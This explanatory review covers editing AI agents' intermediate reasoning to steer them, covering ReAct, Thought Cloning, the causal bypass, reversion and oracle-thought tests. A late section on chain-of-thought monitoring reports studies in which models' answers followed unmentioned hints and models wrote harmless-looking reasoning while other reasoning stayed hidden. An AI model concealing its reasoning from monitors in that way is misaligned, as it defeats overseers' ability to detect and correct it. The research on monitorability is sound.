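# Steering AI agents by editing their intermediate reasoning

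## What it means to edit an agent's thoughts

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a file, clicking a link, or moving a robot's arm. Many agents also write text before they act, which might be a plan, a guess about where something is, or a note that the last step failed. A person can pause the agent after it writes this text, edit it, and let the agent continue from the edited version. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried this by hand on a run of a text-based household game. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed it as a way to steer agents that learn to imitate human thinking.

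Here, a *thought* is a piece of text that an agent produces before an action and then receives back as input. The sequence of thoughts before an action or an answer is the *reasoning chain*, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought. The *operator* is the person who watches the agent and may step in. In a *thought edit*, someone other than the agent deletes, replaces or inserts text in the reasoning chain, and the agent continues from the changed text.

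### A thought is an input, not only a log

An agent without thoughts runs in a loop. It receives an observation, and its *policy*, the learned rule that maps what it has seen to its next action, picks an action. The action changes the environment, and a new observation comes back. Yao and colleagues write the policy as π(a_t | c_t), the probability of action a_t given the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. They then let the agent choose any string of language as an action. Such a string, or thought, doesn't affect the environment or produce an observation, but it is added to the context that later actions depend on. Editing a thought before the policy picks its next action can therefore change what the agent does, while editing a log afterwards cannot.

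A policy can receive a sentence in its input and ignore it, though. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests directly whether reasoning influences what an agent does. Its agents, the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Each test used two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs of histories. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though its input still included the record of the lock. It moved the file almost as often as when the file was actually unlocked (45 pairs).

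Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way in that test, but not in a harder one. When an event during the run had toggled the lock, so that the model had to work out its current state, a swap still redirected Qwen3-8B but changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. The thought's influence on the action therefore varies, even between two small models from one developer. A *bypass* is a route by which the observation or the instruction affects the action without passing through the thought. Editing the thought cannot change that effect.

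### How agents come to write thoughts

How much a thought matters probably depends on how the agent learned to write it. The oldest way to train an agent from examples is *behavioural cloning*, which uses recorded demonstrations to train a policy to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. If the demonstrators think out loud, the policy can learn to reproduce their thoughts as well.

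When a model produces a sequence, each output becomes part of the input for the next. In *teacher forcing*, the model is trained with the correct earlier outputs in place of its own. *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces the term to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. A common worry is that a model trained this way never learns to cope with its own predictions, so early mistakes pile up. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) examines this worry under the name of exposure bias. An agent that has seen only correct thoughts in training has never practiced noticing a wrong one, so it would probably follow bad edits as well as good ones.

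A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a long reasoning chain before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as typical, and finds no obvious difference in structure between most such models and earlier chat models. They differ in how they are trained. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) attributes recent progress to reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. These rewards score the answer without checking whether the thoughts in the reasoning chain are true or describe how the model reached that answer.

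Robots increasingly run on *vision-language-action policies*. Developers make them by taking a large model that already handles images and text and fine-tuning it on recordings of robots at work (*World Model for Robot Learning*, 2026). *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) formally defines such a policy as a function from camera images, a written instruction and, optionally, readings of the robot's own joints to a motor action. This definition includes no intermediate reasoning, so an operator can edit a policy's thoughts only if the developers have also trained it to write text before it acts. Even then, the images and the instruction may affect the action without passing through that text.

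### One edit, step by step

Suppose an agent in a maze has to fetch a green ball. It is in a room with a blue door and a red door, and the ball is behind the red one. The agent has written two thoughts, first that the ball is behind the blue door and then that it should open that door.

The operator pauses the agent before it moves, reads its chain of thought, and compares it with what she knows of the maze, perhaps from a map or from something the agent saw ten steps earlier. Then she has to locate the error. Here the agent's belief about the ball is wrong, and its plan to open the blue door follows from that belief. If the agent had written that the ball was behind the red door and then that it should open the blue one, the belief would be right and the plan would need correcting.

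The operator in the maze does better to change both the belief and the plan, so that the reasoning ends with a plan to open the red door. If she corrects only the belief, "open the blue door" remains as the last words before the action. Mouseli and Moayedi found something similar when they changed only the explicit statements about locks inside a finished piece of reasoning: the model's move changed in just one pair. Accurate facts without any reasoning were not enough either. Given a correct table of every lock but no reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 49% with neither table nor reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that the action appears to follow what the reasoning recommends doing.

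The person editing a thought resumes the agent from the new text, but the edit can affect the agent only if the model receives that text. The standard chat templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 drop the reasoning of earlier turns from the prompt, so a correction to a thought from three turns ago would not reach the model.

Last, she checks whether the edit worked. If the agent opens the red door, that is encouraging but weak evidence, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the agent might have opened it anyway. For a fair check, she repeats the situation several times with the edit and several times without it. She also watches what the agent does after its next action. Two steps later, it may write that the ball must be behind the blue door after all and turn round, which is called a *reversion* because the agent returns to its earlier plan.

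Because the operator knows where the ball is, her correction is an *oracle thought*, a thought known to be correct that someone outside the agent supplies to test what the agent does with it. If the agent receives it and still walks to the blue door, the problem is in how the agent turns thoughts into actions, and improving its thoughts will not fix that.

She could instead have deleted the belief about the blue door and let the agent write a new one. She could have inserted a sentence, such as one saying that the agent has not yet looked behind the red door, and left the rest unchanged. Or she could have used *resampling*, having the model generate the passage again, perhaps many times, and keeping a version with the wanted property. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an intervention *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what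 came before it. An *off-policy edit* inserts text that the model would have been unlikely to write, such as a sentence written by a person or taken from a different context.

A handwritten thought contains exactly what the operator wants, but it may fit badly with the text around it. Resampling gives a better fit, but it works only if the model sometimes writes the wanted thought unaided. If an agent names the blue door in every one of a hundred samples, the operator has no alternative to select. After a deletion, the same idea may reappear a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues count how many times an idea must be removed before it stops reappearing.

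### Other ways to get the agent to the red door

If the operator tells the agent to try the red door, that new instruction leaves the agent's existing reasoning as it was. *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents, records a run as a sequence of separate items: user messages, the agent's own messages with its reasoning, its tool calls, and the resulting observations. An instruction adds a user message to this sequence, while a thought edit rewrites one of the agent's own messages. Yao and colleagues argue that an edit can do whatever changing the goal through dialogue can do, and can also alter what the agent believes and how it reasons.

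She could also take the controls and walk the agent through the red door herself. Imitation learning has long used this sort of human control, mostly as a source of training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, the learned policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state it visits, and a new policy learns from these pairs and all the earlier data. This doesn't require a takeover, since the learner can stay in control while the expert only labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that labelling without full control can be unsafe and is likely to make human labels worse, so their variant lets the expert step in when the policy struggles. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes that arrangement from methods in which the robot requests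 help at unfamiliar or risky moments, and *TimelyDAgger* (2026) studies when an expert should take over from a vision-language-action policy. All these methods record the operator's actions but not her reason for preferring the red door, whereas a thought edit can consist entirely of that reason.

Researchers can also edit a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it computes. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that asked needless questions. When told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, the agent would ask which draft the user meant, even though the workspace held only one such draft. Setting a single coordinate of the activations at the point where the agent decided what to do turned between 72% and 100% of these questions into correct actions, depending on which of five model families was tested. Random changes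 of the same kind did so in at most one of 74 cases. The agent replied in one line without writing out its thoughts, so there was no reasoning text to edit. In four of the five families, the activations correctly represented the request as unambiguous, but changing that representation had no effect on whether the agent asked. An instruction in the system prompt made matters worse, raising the workload of a simulated supervisor in every repetition.

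That kind of control requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, while editing a thought requires only the text and a way to put the edited version back.

Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it affects every later run. Its side effects are hard to predict. Zavattari and colleagues used the same corrections in two ways: ordinary behavioural cloning and an update confined to the layers where they had located the decision. For one model family, the confined update worked, while cloning damaged the agent's habit of asking when a request really was ambiguous. Cloning did better for three other families, and results for the fifth varied between repetitions. The rule they had written in advance to predict which method would suit which model failed, and so did a revised version. These results are a reason for caution, but they may not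 generalize, because they come from one small artificial task with a rule-based program standing in for the human supervisor. Editing a thought leaves the weights unchanged, so it may fix the current run, but the agent may head for the blue door again in a later one unless someone also trains the model on the corrected run.

### What actions alone conceal

Reading an agent's thoughts is most promising when the agent was trained by imitation, because such an agent's faults are so hard to trace from its behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recorded images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can score well on the recordings by braking when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on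 only after braking has begun.

Ordinary testing does not reveal this. De Haan and colleagues trained policies to play Pong and found that marking the previous action on the screen made the policy better at predicting held-out expert moves but worse at playing. They also report simulated driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy that could see the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one that could not, but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recorded data and poor performance once the agent acts for itself.

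Mistakes also compound over time. A cloned policy that makes one mistake lands in a situation the expert never met, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and colleagues show that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that allows up to ten mistakes in a hundred-step task, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent. The crash that the operator sees may come many steps after the mistake that caused it.

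When a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its actions alone don't show why. The agent may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have learned to brake only when the brake light is on, and the two faults need different repairs. A written thought that the brake light is off and the car should keep going would identify the second fault. But an agent that imitates drivers' thoughts learns to write what drivers say, which is that there is a pedestrian ahead and they must brake. The agent could write exactly that while its braking still depends on the light. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determines the action, and nobody can judge it from the text alone.

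Hu and Clune claim that reading an agent's thoughts shows why it failed and that changing them corrects it. The evidence has to test diagnosis and correction separately, because either can hold without the other. The driving agent might obey an inserted order to brake even though its own thoughts never showed that it relied on the brake light. Macar and colleagues make the general point that reasoning text can affect behaviour without explaining what goes on inside the model. In the maze, the operator might correctly identify the error in the agent's thoughts and fix it, but then see the agent revert to it. To test diagnosis, an experimenter needs to know independently what caused the failure, ideally because she planted the fault. To test correction, she needs matched runs with and without the edit. An edit can also help with diagnosis, in the same way that de Haan and colleagues recommend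 setting the brake light by hand to see whether the braking changes.

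## Theory of when a changed thought changes the action

For an agent that thinks before it acts, each step of the policy divides in two. Let h_t be the history at step t, meaning the instruction, the observations so far, the past actions and the earlier thoughts. The agent first draws a thought th_t with probability π(th_t | h_t), and then draws an action a_t with probability π(a_t | h_t, th_t). *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) uses the same factorisation for a language model that answers a question, with the reasoning in place of the thought and the answer in place of the action. If nobody interferes, the probability of an action is a sum over every thought the agent might have written:

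π(a_t | h_t) = Σ_th π(th | h_t) · π(a_t | h_t, th)

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines reasoning by an expression of this kind.

An edit skips the thought step. The operator sets the thought to some text th* and the agent carries out only the action step. The effect of the edit is the change in the action distribution when everything else stays as it was:

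π(a_t | h_t, do(th_t = th*)) − π(a_t | h_t)

The do() operator comes from causal inference and marks a variable that someone sets from outside. De Haan and colleagues explain that it removes every arrow leading into that variable in a causal diagram. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of replacing a model's reasoning in the same way.

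Suppose the agent in the maze writes that the ball is behind the blue door 80% of the time and behind the red door 20% of the time. It opens the red door with probability 0.1 after a "blue" thought and 0.9 after a "red" thought. Without intervention, it therefore opens the red door with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the operator writes the "red" thought instead, the probability rises to 0.9, an increase of 0.64. Compared with only those runs in which the agent had already written "blue", the increase is 0.8. Both figures are legitimate, but they use different baselines, and a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

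Unedited runs would not give either figure. An agent that writes "the ball is behind the red door" may have just seen the ball there, and might go to the door because of what it saw rather than what it wrote. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing only the reasoning text and keeping the images, the instruction and the model's weights the same. The paper also inserts plausible but wrong reasoning to check that the model follows the conclusion and isn't merely copying a phrase such as "turn right".

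Under the two formulas, an edit can fail in three ways. If π(a_t | h_t, th) is the same for every thought, the edit doesn't affect the action. If it varies, the agent may still misinterpret the edited text and take an action that the operator didn't intend. Even if the edit works at first, the mistaken thought may return, because the agent draws its next thought from π(th | h_{t+1}), and the history still holds most of what produced the mistake.

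### How wide the bypass is

The thought step and the action step both receive the history, so the history can influence the action without going through the thought. In Hu and Clune's design, for instance, the component that chooses actions receives the mission and all the observations so far, along with the current thought.

To test whether language models bypass their reasoning, Bao and colleagues changed the reasoning while keeping the instruction fixed, then changed the instruction while keeping the reasoning fixed. They distinguish four causal structures.

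| Structure | What the answer depends on | What an edit to the reasoning does |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The reasoning | Changes the answer |
| Common cause | The instruction | Nothing |
| Full connection | Both | Changes the answer, but the instruction can pull against it |
| Isolation | Neither | Nothing |

GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, showed different causal structures on different tasks. On school word problems, it behaved like a causal chain. Random digits in the reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a misleading hint in the instruction made no difference when the reasoning was unchanged. On the addition of long numbers, corrupted reasoning barely changed accuracy (78% to 76%), but a hint that named a wrong total cut it to 23%. Even with fully correct reasoning supplied, the hint reduced accuracy to 20%. Multiplication showed a full connection, as corrupted reasoning reduced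 accuracy to zero and a misleading hint lowered it by 15 points even when the reasoning was correct.

The table's rows depend on significance tests, so "nothing" means that any effect was too small to detect. The model is also long out of date, though *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same four structures to newer reasoning models. The finding that results vary between tasks probably still holds, so an operator who has seen edits work on one kind of task has little reason to assume they will work on another.

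*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that the same internal features had similar effects on the answer whether the model reasoned first or answered directly, and suggests that the model can use these features with or without written reasoning. If that is right, the features can still affect the answer directly after the reasoning text is edited.

Developers can try to train the bypass away. *CASE* (2026) blocks the answer from attending to the instruction, and trains the model to give the same answer when the instruction changes but the reasoning doesn't. *CASE* notes that blocking attention removes only the explicit path. Information about the instruction may already be in the activations that the model computed over the reasoning text. This could also affect a person's edits. The model can still attend to the instruction and the old observations when it computes activations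 for the sentence she inserts, so those activations may carry traces of what she wanted to overrule.

However, an agent still needs a bypass that lets observations affect its actions directly. The thought "Open the red door" doesn't specify how far away the handle is, so a robot arm needs the camera image to reach it. The operator needs the thought to determine what the agent does, and the observation to determine only how it does it.

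*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a standard method to measure the two routes. An experimenter changes the input, for example by adding a hint, but holds the reasoning fixed. Any resulting change in the answer is the natural direct effect, or bypass. The experimenter then keeps the original input but substitutes the reasoning that the changed input would have produced. The resulting change in the answer is the natural indirect effect, which occurs through the reasoning.

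### Why imitation leaves the bypass open

Training on recorded demonstrations does little to make a policy rely on the thought rather than the observation. If the expert sees a red door, says "open the red door" and opens it, a policy can predict the recorded action equally well from the picture alone or the sentence alone.

This is the causal confusion in de Haan and colleagues' example of the car with the brake light. They explain that what the driver saw and did a second ago affects both what the dashboard shows now and what the driver does next, so the light and the braking are correlated even though the light doesn't cause the braking. The correlation breaks once the policy drives, because its own actions then determine what it sees. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) later reported tests of the same kind, and all the standard imitation methods it compared failed them. A typical cloned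 agent learned to copy its previous action.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by using interventions to find out which inputs the expert was responding to. They trained a single policy that could run with any subset of its n inputs switched off, which gave 2^n candidate explanations of the expert's behavior. They then let the policy act under different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to approach the performance of a policy that had never seen the misleading cue. In Pong, the selected inputs captured the ball and the paddles but left out the digit that showed the previous action. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped on the two control tasks, but not on the Atari games. The method did less well when a single input mixed real causes with misleading ones, so these results depend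 on having inputs that keep the two separate.

Editing an agent's thoughts will not change its actions if the action step has learned to use only the observation. But if that step relies too heavily on the thoughts, the agent will follow any edit, including a false one.

### Whether the policy can interpret the correction

An action can depend on a thought without responding to it as the operator intends. The best-studied parallel is an image classifier that works in two steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models of the form f(g(x)), where g turns an input x, such as a knee x-ray, into a short list of concepts a specialist would recognise, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The function f then uses those concepts to predict the severity of arthritis. The prediction depends on the x-ray only through the concepts. A radiologist who sees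 that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and rerun f.

An oracle that supplied true concept values stood in for the radiologist. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also helped on a second task, naming bird species from photographs, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

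How much corrections helped a model depended on how the researchers had trained f. One version learned from true concept values and another from the values that g predicted. The version trained on true values was slightly worse without corrections (an error of 0.435 against 0.418) but better when the oracle replaced all ten concepts, as one would expect, since it had learned to use true values. In a third version, which trained f and g together and put little weight on getting the concepts right, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error. Replacing f with a simpler linear function also made corrections less effective, although accuracy before any correction was about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Two models can therefore be equally accurate, both overall and in identifying bone spurs, and still differ in how much a correction helps.

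How an agent's action step responds to an edited thought may depend on the thoughts it learned from. If it learned from correct thoughts, as in teacher forcing, it should handle correct thoughts well. But if it learned from the agent's own thoughts, with their usual errors and phrasing, an operator's clean sentence may be unfamiliar input.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced learned concepts back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The underlying problem is usually called information leakage, which means that the value stored for a concept holds more information about other concepts, or about the final answer, than the true concept would. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is too short to describe the task. If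 the number for "bone spurs" also contains some information about joint width, a radiologist who overwrites it changes two things while meaning to change one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises this objection to such edits.

Papers disagree about how much leakage interferes with corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalised leakage in training and found that accuracy then rose with each additional group of concepts corrected. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several designs that allow leakage accept corrections at least as well as designs with hardly any, so leakage does not always spoil corrections. For this defence to hold, the correction must not destroy the extra information, and the information about each concept must stay in its own part of the representation. A designer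 can meet these conditions for a fixed list of concepts. It is much less clear that anyone can meet them for free text, where an agent's choice of words might carry information that no reader would notice. This is a reason to prefer small edits to complete rewrites, and perhaps resampled text to handwritten text.

### How long an edit lasts

In Hu and Clune's design, the action step receives only the current thought, while earlier thoughts go to the component that generates the next thought. An edit at step t can therefore affect the action at step t directly, but it can affect later actions only through later thoughts and the changes the agent has made to its environment. ReAct keeps every thought in the context, so later steps receive the edited sentence along with the older reasoning that led to the mistake it was meant to correct.

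If the agent reverts with probability r at each step, independently of earlier steps, an edit survives k steps with probability (1 − r)^k. If r is 0.1, the edit survives 5 steps with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59 and 10 steps with probability 0.9^10 = 0.35. By the seventh step, the agent is more likely than not to have reverted. For an edit to have a 90% chance of lasting 10 steps, r would have to be about 0.01. These losses also multiply with others, such as the agent failing to act on a corrected thought. If it acts on a corrected thought only nine times in ten, the chance that the edit is still in place after five steps and the agent acts on it falls to 0.53.

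A constant r is a simplifying assumption, and real agents may well not fit it. If half of all edits never revert and the other half revert with probability 0.2 at each step, the reversion rate at the first step is still 0.1, but 55% of edits survive 10 steps instead of 35%. Extrapolating from the first step would then badly underestimate how long edits last. The risk of reversion could also fall as the agent gathers observations that fit the correction, or jump when it finds one that seems to contradict it. An experimenter therefore has to measure survival at several points after the edit, as later experiments on language models do.

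How long an edit has to last depends on the task. In the maze, it must last until the agent is through the red door and can see the ball. That might take two steps, and at r = 0.1 the chance that the edit lasts that long is 0.81. At the same rate, the chance that it lasts fifty steps is about 0.5%. For long runs, the operator can watch for reversions and edit again, or put the correction somewhere more permanent, such as the instruction.

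Perfect persistence would also be a fault. Consecutive thoughts in demonstrations are often nearly identical, so an agent trained by imitation may learn to repeat its last thought, much as de Haan and colleagues' policies relied on their last action. An edit to such an agent's thought would last, but the agent might also keep looking for a ball it had already picked up.

### Using oracle thoughts to locate failures

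An operator can find out whether an agent's failures come from its thinking or its acting by supplying correct thoughts, called oracle thoughts. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with its own thoughts and 90 of the same tasks with oracle thoughts. 30 of its original 40 failures came from thinking, since correct thoughts fixed them. The agent failed the other 10 tasks even with correct thoughts, so the problem there was in acting. A developer with these figures should work on the thoughts first.

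The calculation assumes that the supplied thoughts don't cause the agent to fail any task it solved before. If they do, the calculation understates how many of the original failures came from thinking. For example, if the thoughts fix 35 failures and cause 5 new ones, the agent still solves 90 tasks, but 35 of its 40 original failures came from thinking and only 5 from acting. The totals alone are consistent with 30 to 40 failures from thinking and the remaining 0 to 10 from acting. Recording the result for each task solves this problem, with several runs per task if the agent's behaviour is partly random.

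The assumption does fail in practice. For example, true concepts made Koh and colleagues' third version slightly worse. Bao and colleagues effectively ran an oracle test when they gave GPT-3.5 correct reasoning. Accuracy on word problems rose from 74% to 100%, so every failure lay in the reasoning. On multiplication it rose from 45% to 64%, so if no right answers became wrong, about 18 points of the failures lay in the reasoning and 36 in getting from correct reasoning to the answer. On addition, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.8%. The drop isn't statistically significant, but some problems in that sample must have gone from right to wrong, so the simple split doesn't apply.

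The oracle's perfect score may show little more than that the model can copy, because a worked solution to a word problem usually ends with the answer. To separate failures of thinking from failures of acting fairly, the supplied thought should contain exactly what a good thought by the agent would contain. In a task with many steps, the experimenter also has to supply a correct thought at every step. If she supplies it only once and the agent later returns to its own mistaken reasoning, she will count a failure of thinking as a failure of acting.

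### Reasoning a task requires, and reasoning that rationalises

For some tasks, there is an argument that the thought must influence the action. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) considers whether a person or program that reads a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour. Earlier studies had found models whose answers followed a planted hint that their reasoning never mentioned. As *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) summarises the argument, those failures came from tasks that the models could do without written reasoning, so the text was a rationalisation written after the answer had been computed. If a task requires written reasoning, then on this argument the computation has to appear in the text, where a monitor can find it.

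*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each token, and it can return to an earlier layer only if the model writes it out as text and reads it back. The paper adds that this text need not be understandable or complete, and that a model could in principle write harmless-looking reasoning while other relevant reasoning stays hidden.

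Bürger and colleagues show that this second worry is real. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the reasoning as necessary when the model, forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. Then they removed one attribute from the record and sampled the reasoning again many times. If the rate of correct answers falls from p₁ to p₀ without the attribute, at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers depended at least partly on it. This lower bound averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine", although the reasoning almost never used either as a factor.

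Bürger and colleagues conclude that reasoning can be necessary at several levels. A model may need its reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take account of the patient's age in a single step at the end. The reasoning is then necessary for the diagnosis but not for the influence of age. At a higher level, the attribute can't influence the answer without the reasoning. To find out which level applied, the researchers added the attribute at the point where the model had settled on an answer, with the reasoning and its activations held fixed. This moved the answer by only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had gone through the reasoning without appearing in it. They still expect reasoning to become readable when a model must devote many consecutive steps to one thing, which would fit Emmons and colleagues' results.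 Their experiments cover only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

The argument about reading an agent's thoughts only partly carries over to writing them. If an agent can't do a task without its reasoning, deleting or scrambling that reasoning will change what happens. But this guarantees only that an operator can make the agent fail. To redirect the agent, the operator also needs it to interpret the new text and not revert to its earlier plan, and an agent that needs its reasoning won't necessarily do either.

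She also needs to edit the right part of the reasoning. If the patient's age affects the diagnosis in a single step at the end, rewriting a sentence about age may change nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the rest of its reasoning. And if the patient's sex biases the whole chain without being mentioned, she has no sentence to correct.

In another respect, writing a model's reasoning is easier than reading it. An operator who knows the right diagnosis can correct a case by writing that diagnosis in as the conclusion, without learning what misled the model. Mouseli and Moayedi found that an agent's action follows what its reasoning recommends, which suggests that this will often work.

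An edit can change the action even when the reasoning wasn't necessary. A model that could have answered at once may still follow an edited thought. It then has two routes to an answer, and the argument about necessity doesn't establish which one determines the action when they disagree. Theory therefore gives the operator the least guidance in the rationalising case, so she most needs a measurement there. Many quick actions, such as braking or deleting a file, are probably cases of this kind. Korbak and colleagues warn that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it in their activations. An operator can use Bürger and colleagues' test and make the agent act with an empty thought. If the agent usually takes the same action as before, the thought was not necessary.

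## A simulated agent trained to imitate thoughts and actions

Hu and Clune claim that an operator can diagnose an agent by reading its thoughts and correct it by changing them. They base this claim on a single simulated agent, which they trained with a method they call Thought Cloning, an extension of behavioural cloning. The training data record what a demonstrator saw, thought and did at each step, and the agent learns to reproduce both the thoughts and the actions. Hu and Clune hope to use internet videos of people talking through what they do, but in their experiments the demonstrator was a rule-based program in a small simulated world.

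### Two networks joined by a sentence

The agent consists of two neural networks. At each step, the *thought generator* receives the mission (a written instruction), every observation so far and every earlier thought, and writes a new thought. The *action generator* receives the mission, the same observations and only the newest thought, and picks an action. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the sum, over all steps of all demonstrations, of

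−α log π_u(th_t | m, o_1…o_t, th_1…th_{t−1}) − log π_l(a_t | m, o_1…o_t, th_t)

Here m is the mission, o_t, th_t and a_t are the observation, thought and action at step t, π_u is the thought generator and π_l is the action generator. The first term grows as the thought generator gives less probability to the demonstrator's thought, and the second grows as the action generator gives less probability to the demonstrator's action. Hu and Clune set the weight α to 2, so a probability of one half adds 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 to the loss for the demonstrator's thought but only 0.69 for the demonstrator's action. Their full loss also has a small term that discourages the action generator from concentrating its probability too heavily on one action.

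The thought generator passes only words to the action generator. Word choices are discrete, and this kind of training needs quantities that vary smoothly, so the action term cannot adjust the thought generator, which learns only from the recorded thoughts. Training therefore does not reward the thought generator for encoding extra information for the action generator in its choice of words, which removes one source of the leakage seen in concept bottleneck models. An operator who replaces the sentence replaces everything the action generator receives from the thought generator, but the bypass remains open.

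### A solver's thoughts in a small world

BabyAI is a simulated world of square cells, and BossLevel is its hardest setting. The agent moves through nine rooms that contain coloured balls, boxes and keys, with doors that may be locked. It sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or drop an object, and open or close a door. A mission may require it to go to an object, pick one up, open a door or put one object next to another, or to do several of these in a given order. Some missions take hundreds of steps, and the agent spends most of those steps searching rooms.

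BabyAI comes with a hand-coded solver that can solve any of these mazes step by step. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal state into written thoughts. If the solver was about to open a red door to look for something, the thought was "open red door to explore". They generated a million demonstrations this way. In one 213-step demonstration, the solver has to put a key next to the blue ball and then pick up the green key. Its thoughts include "pickup blue key to complete PutNext mission", "explore unseen area" and "open green door to explore".

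To make the data more like human commentary, they gave each step a 1% chance of starting a stretch of noise, with a random thought and one to six random actions. If all six lengths are equally likely, about 3% of the steps are noise.

After training, the agent completed 96.2% of the missions in mazes it had not seen, compared with 91.2% for ordinary behavioural cloning. The Thought Cloning agent is about four times larger than the ordinary clone, so Hu and Clune ran several controls. In one, they kept both networks but removed the thought term from the loss, and success fell to 65.5%. They conclude that size alone doesn't explain the advantage, but this control did far worse than the ordinary clone, so its extra network was probably hard to train from actions alone. A more convincing control is a behavioural clone of matching size trained on twice as many demonstrations, which reached 92.7%.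 Compared with that clone, imitating thoughts roughly halved the failures, from 7.3% to 3.8%.

Thought Cloning's advantage over behavioural cloning grew on tasks unlike those in training. Hu and Clune measured difficulty by the number of steps the solver needed (84 on average in training, more than 425 in the hardest tests) and by mission complexity. Thought Cloning performed better at every difficulty level on both measures.

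These results suggest that imitating thoughts is useful, but higher success doesn't prove that an agent acts on what it writes. In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, robot policies trained on thoughts performed better even when they acted without writing any.

### The oracle-thought test

Hu and Clune also ran the trained action generator with the solver's thoughts in place of the agent's own. With these oracle thoughts, the agent came close to optimal performance even on the hardest tasks. If failures are divided into thinking and acting, as is usual, this suggests that nearly all of the agent's failures on hard tasks came from thinking. Hu and Clune reach the same conclusion.

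The test is an intervention because it changed only the source of the thoughts and kept the action generator's weights the same. The improvement must therefore have come through the thoughts. Hu and Clune cite it as evidence that "steering agents is possible and effective". However, the solver supplied all of these thoughts, and no person steered the agent in a measured trial. Several things also made the solver's job easier than an operator's would be.

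The solver's thoughts used the exact wording that the action generator was trained on. An operator might instead write "try the room on the left", and the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond. The solver's thoughts also replaced the agent's own throughout, so the agent could not revert to its own thinking. An operator who corrects one thought and lets the agent continue relies on the thought generator, the weaker component, to keep following the correction.

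The oracle thoughts also never conflicted with the mission. They described how to carry it out, so the thought and the bypass pointed to the same actions. Steering matters most when the two conflict, as when an operator wants the agent to leave the green key alone although the mission requires it.

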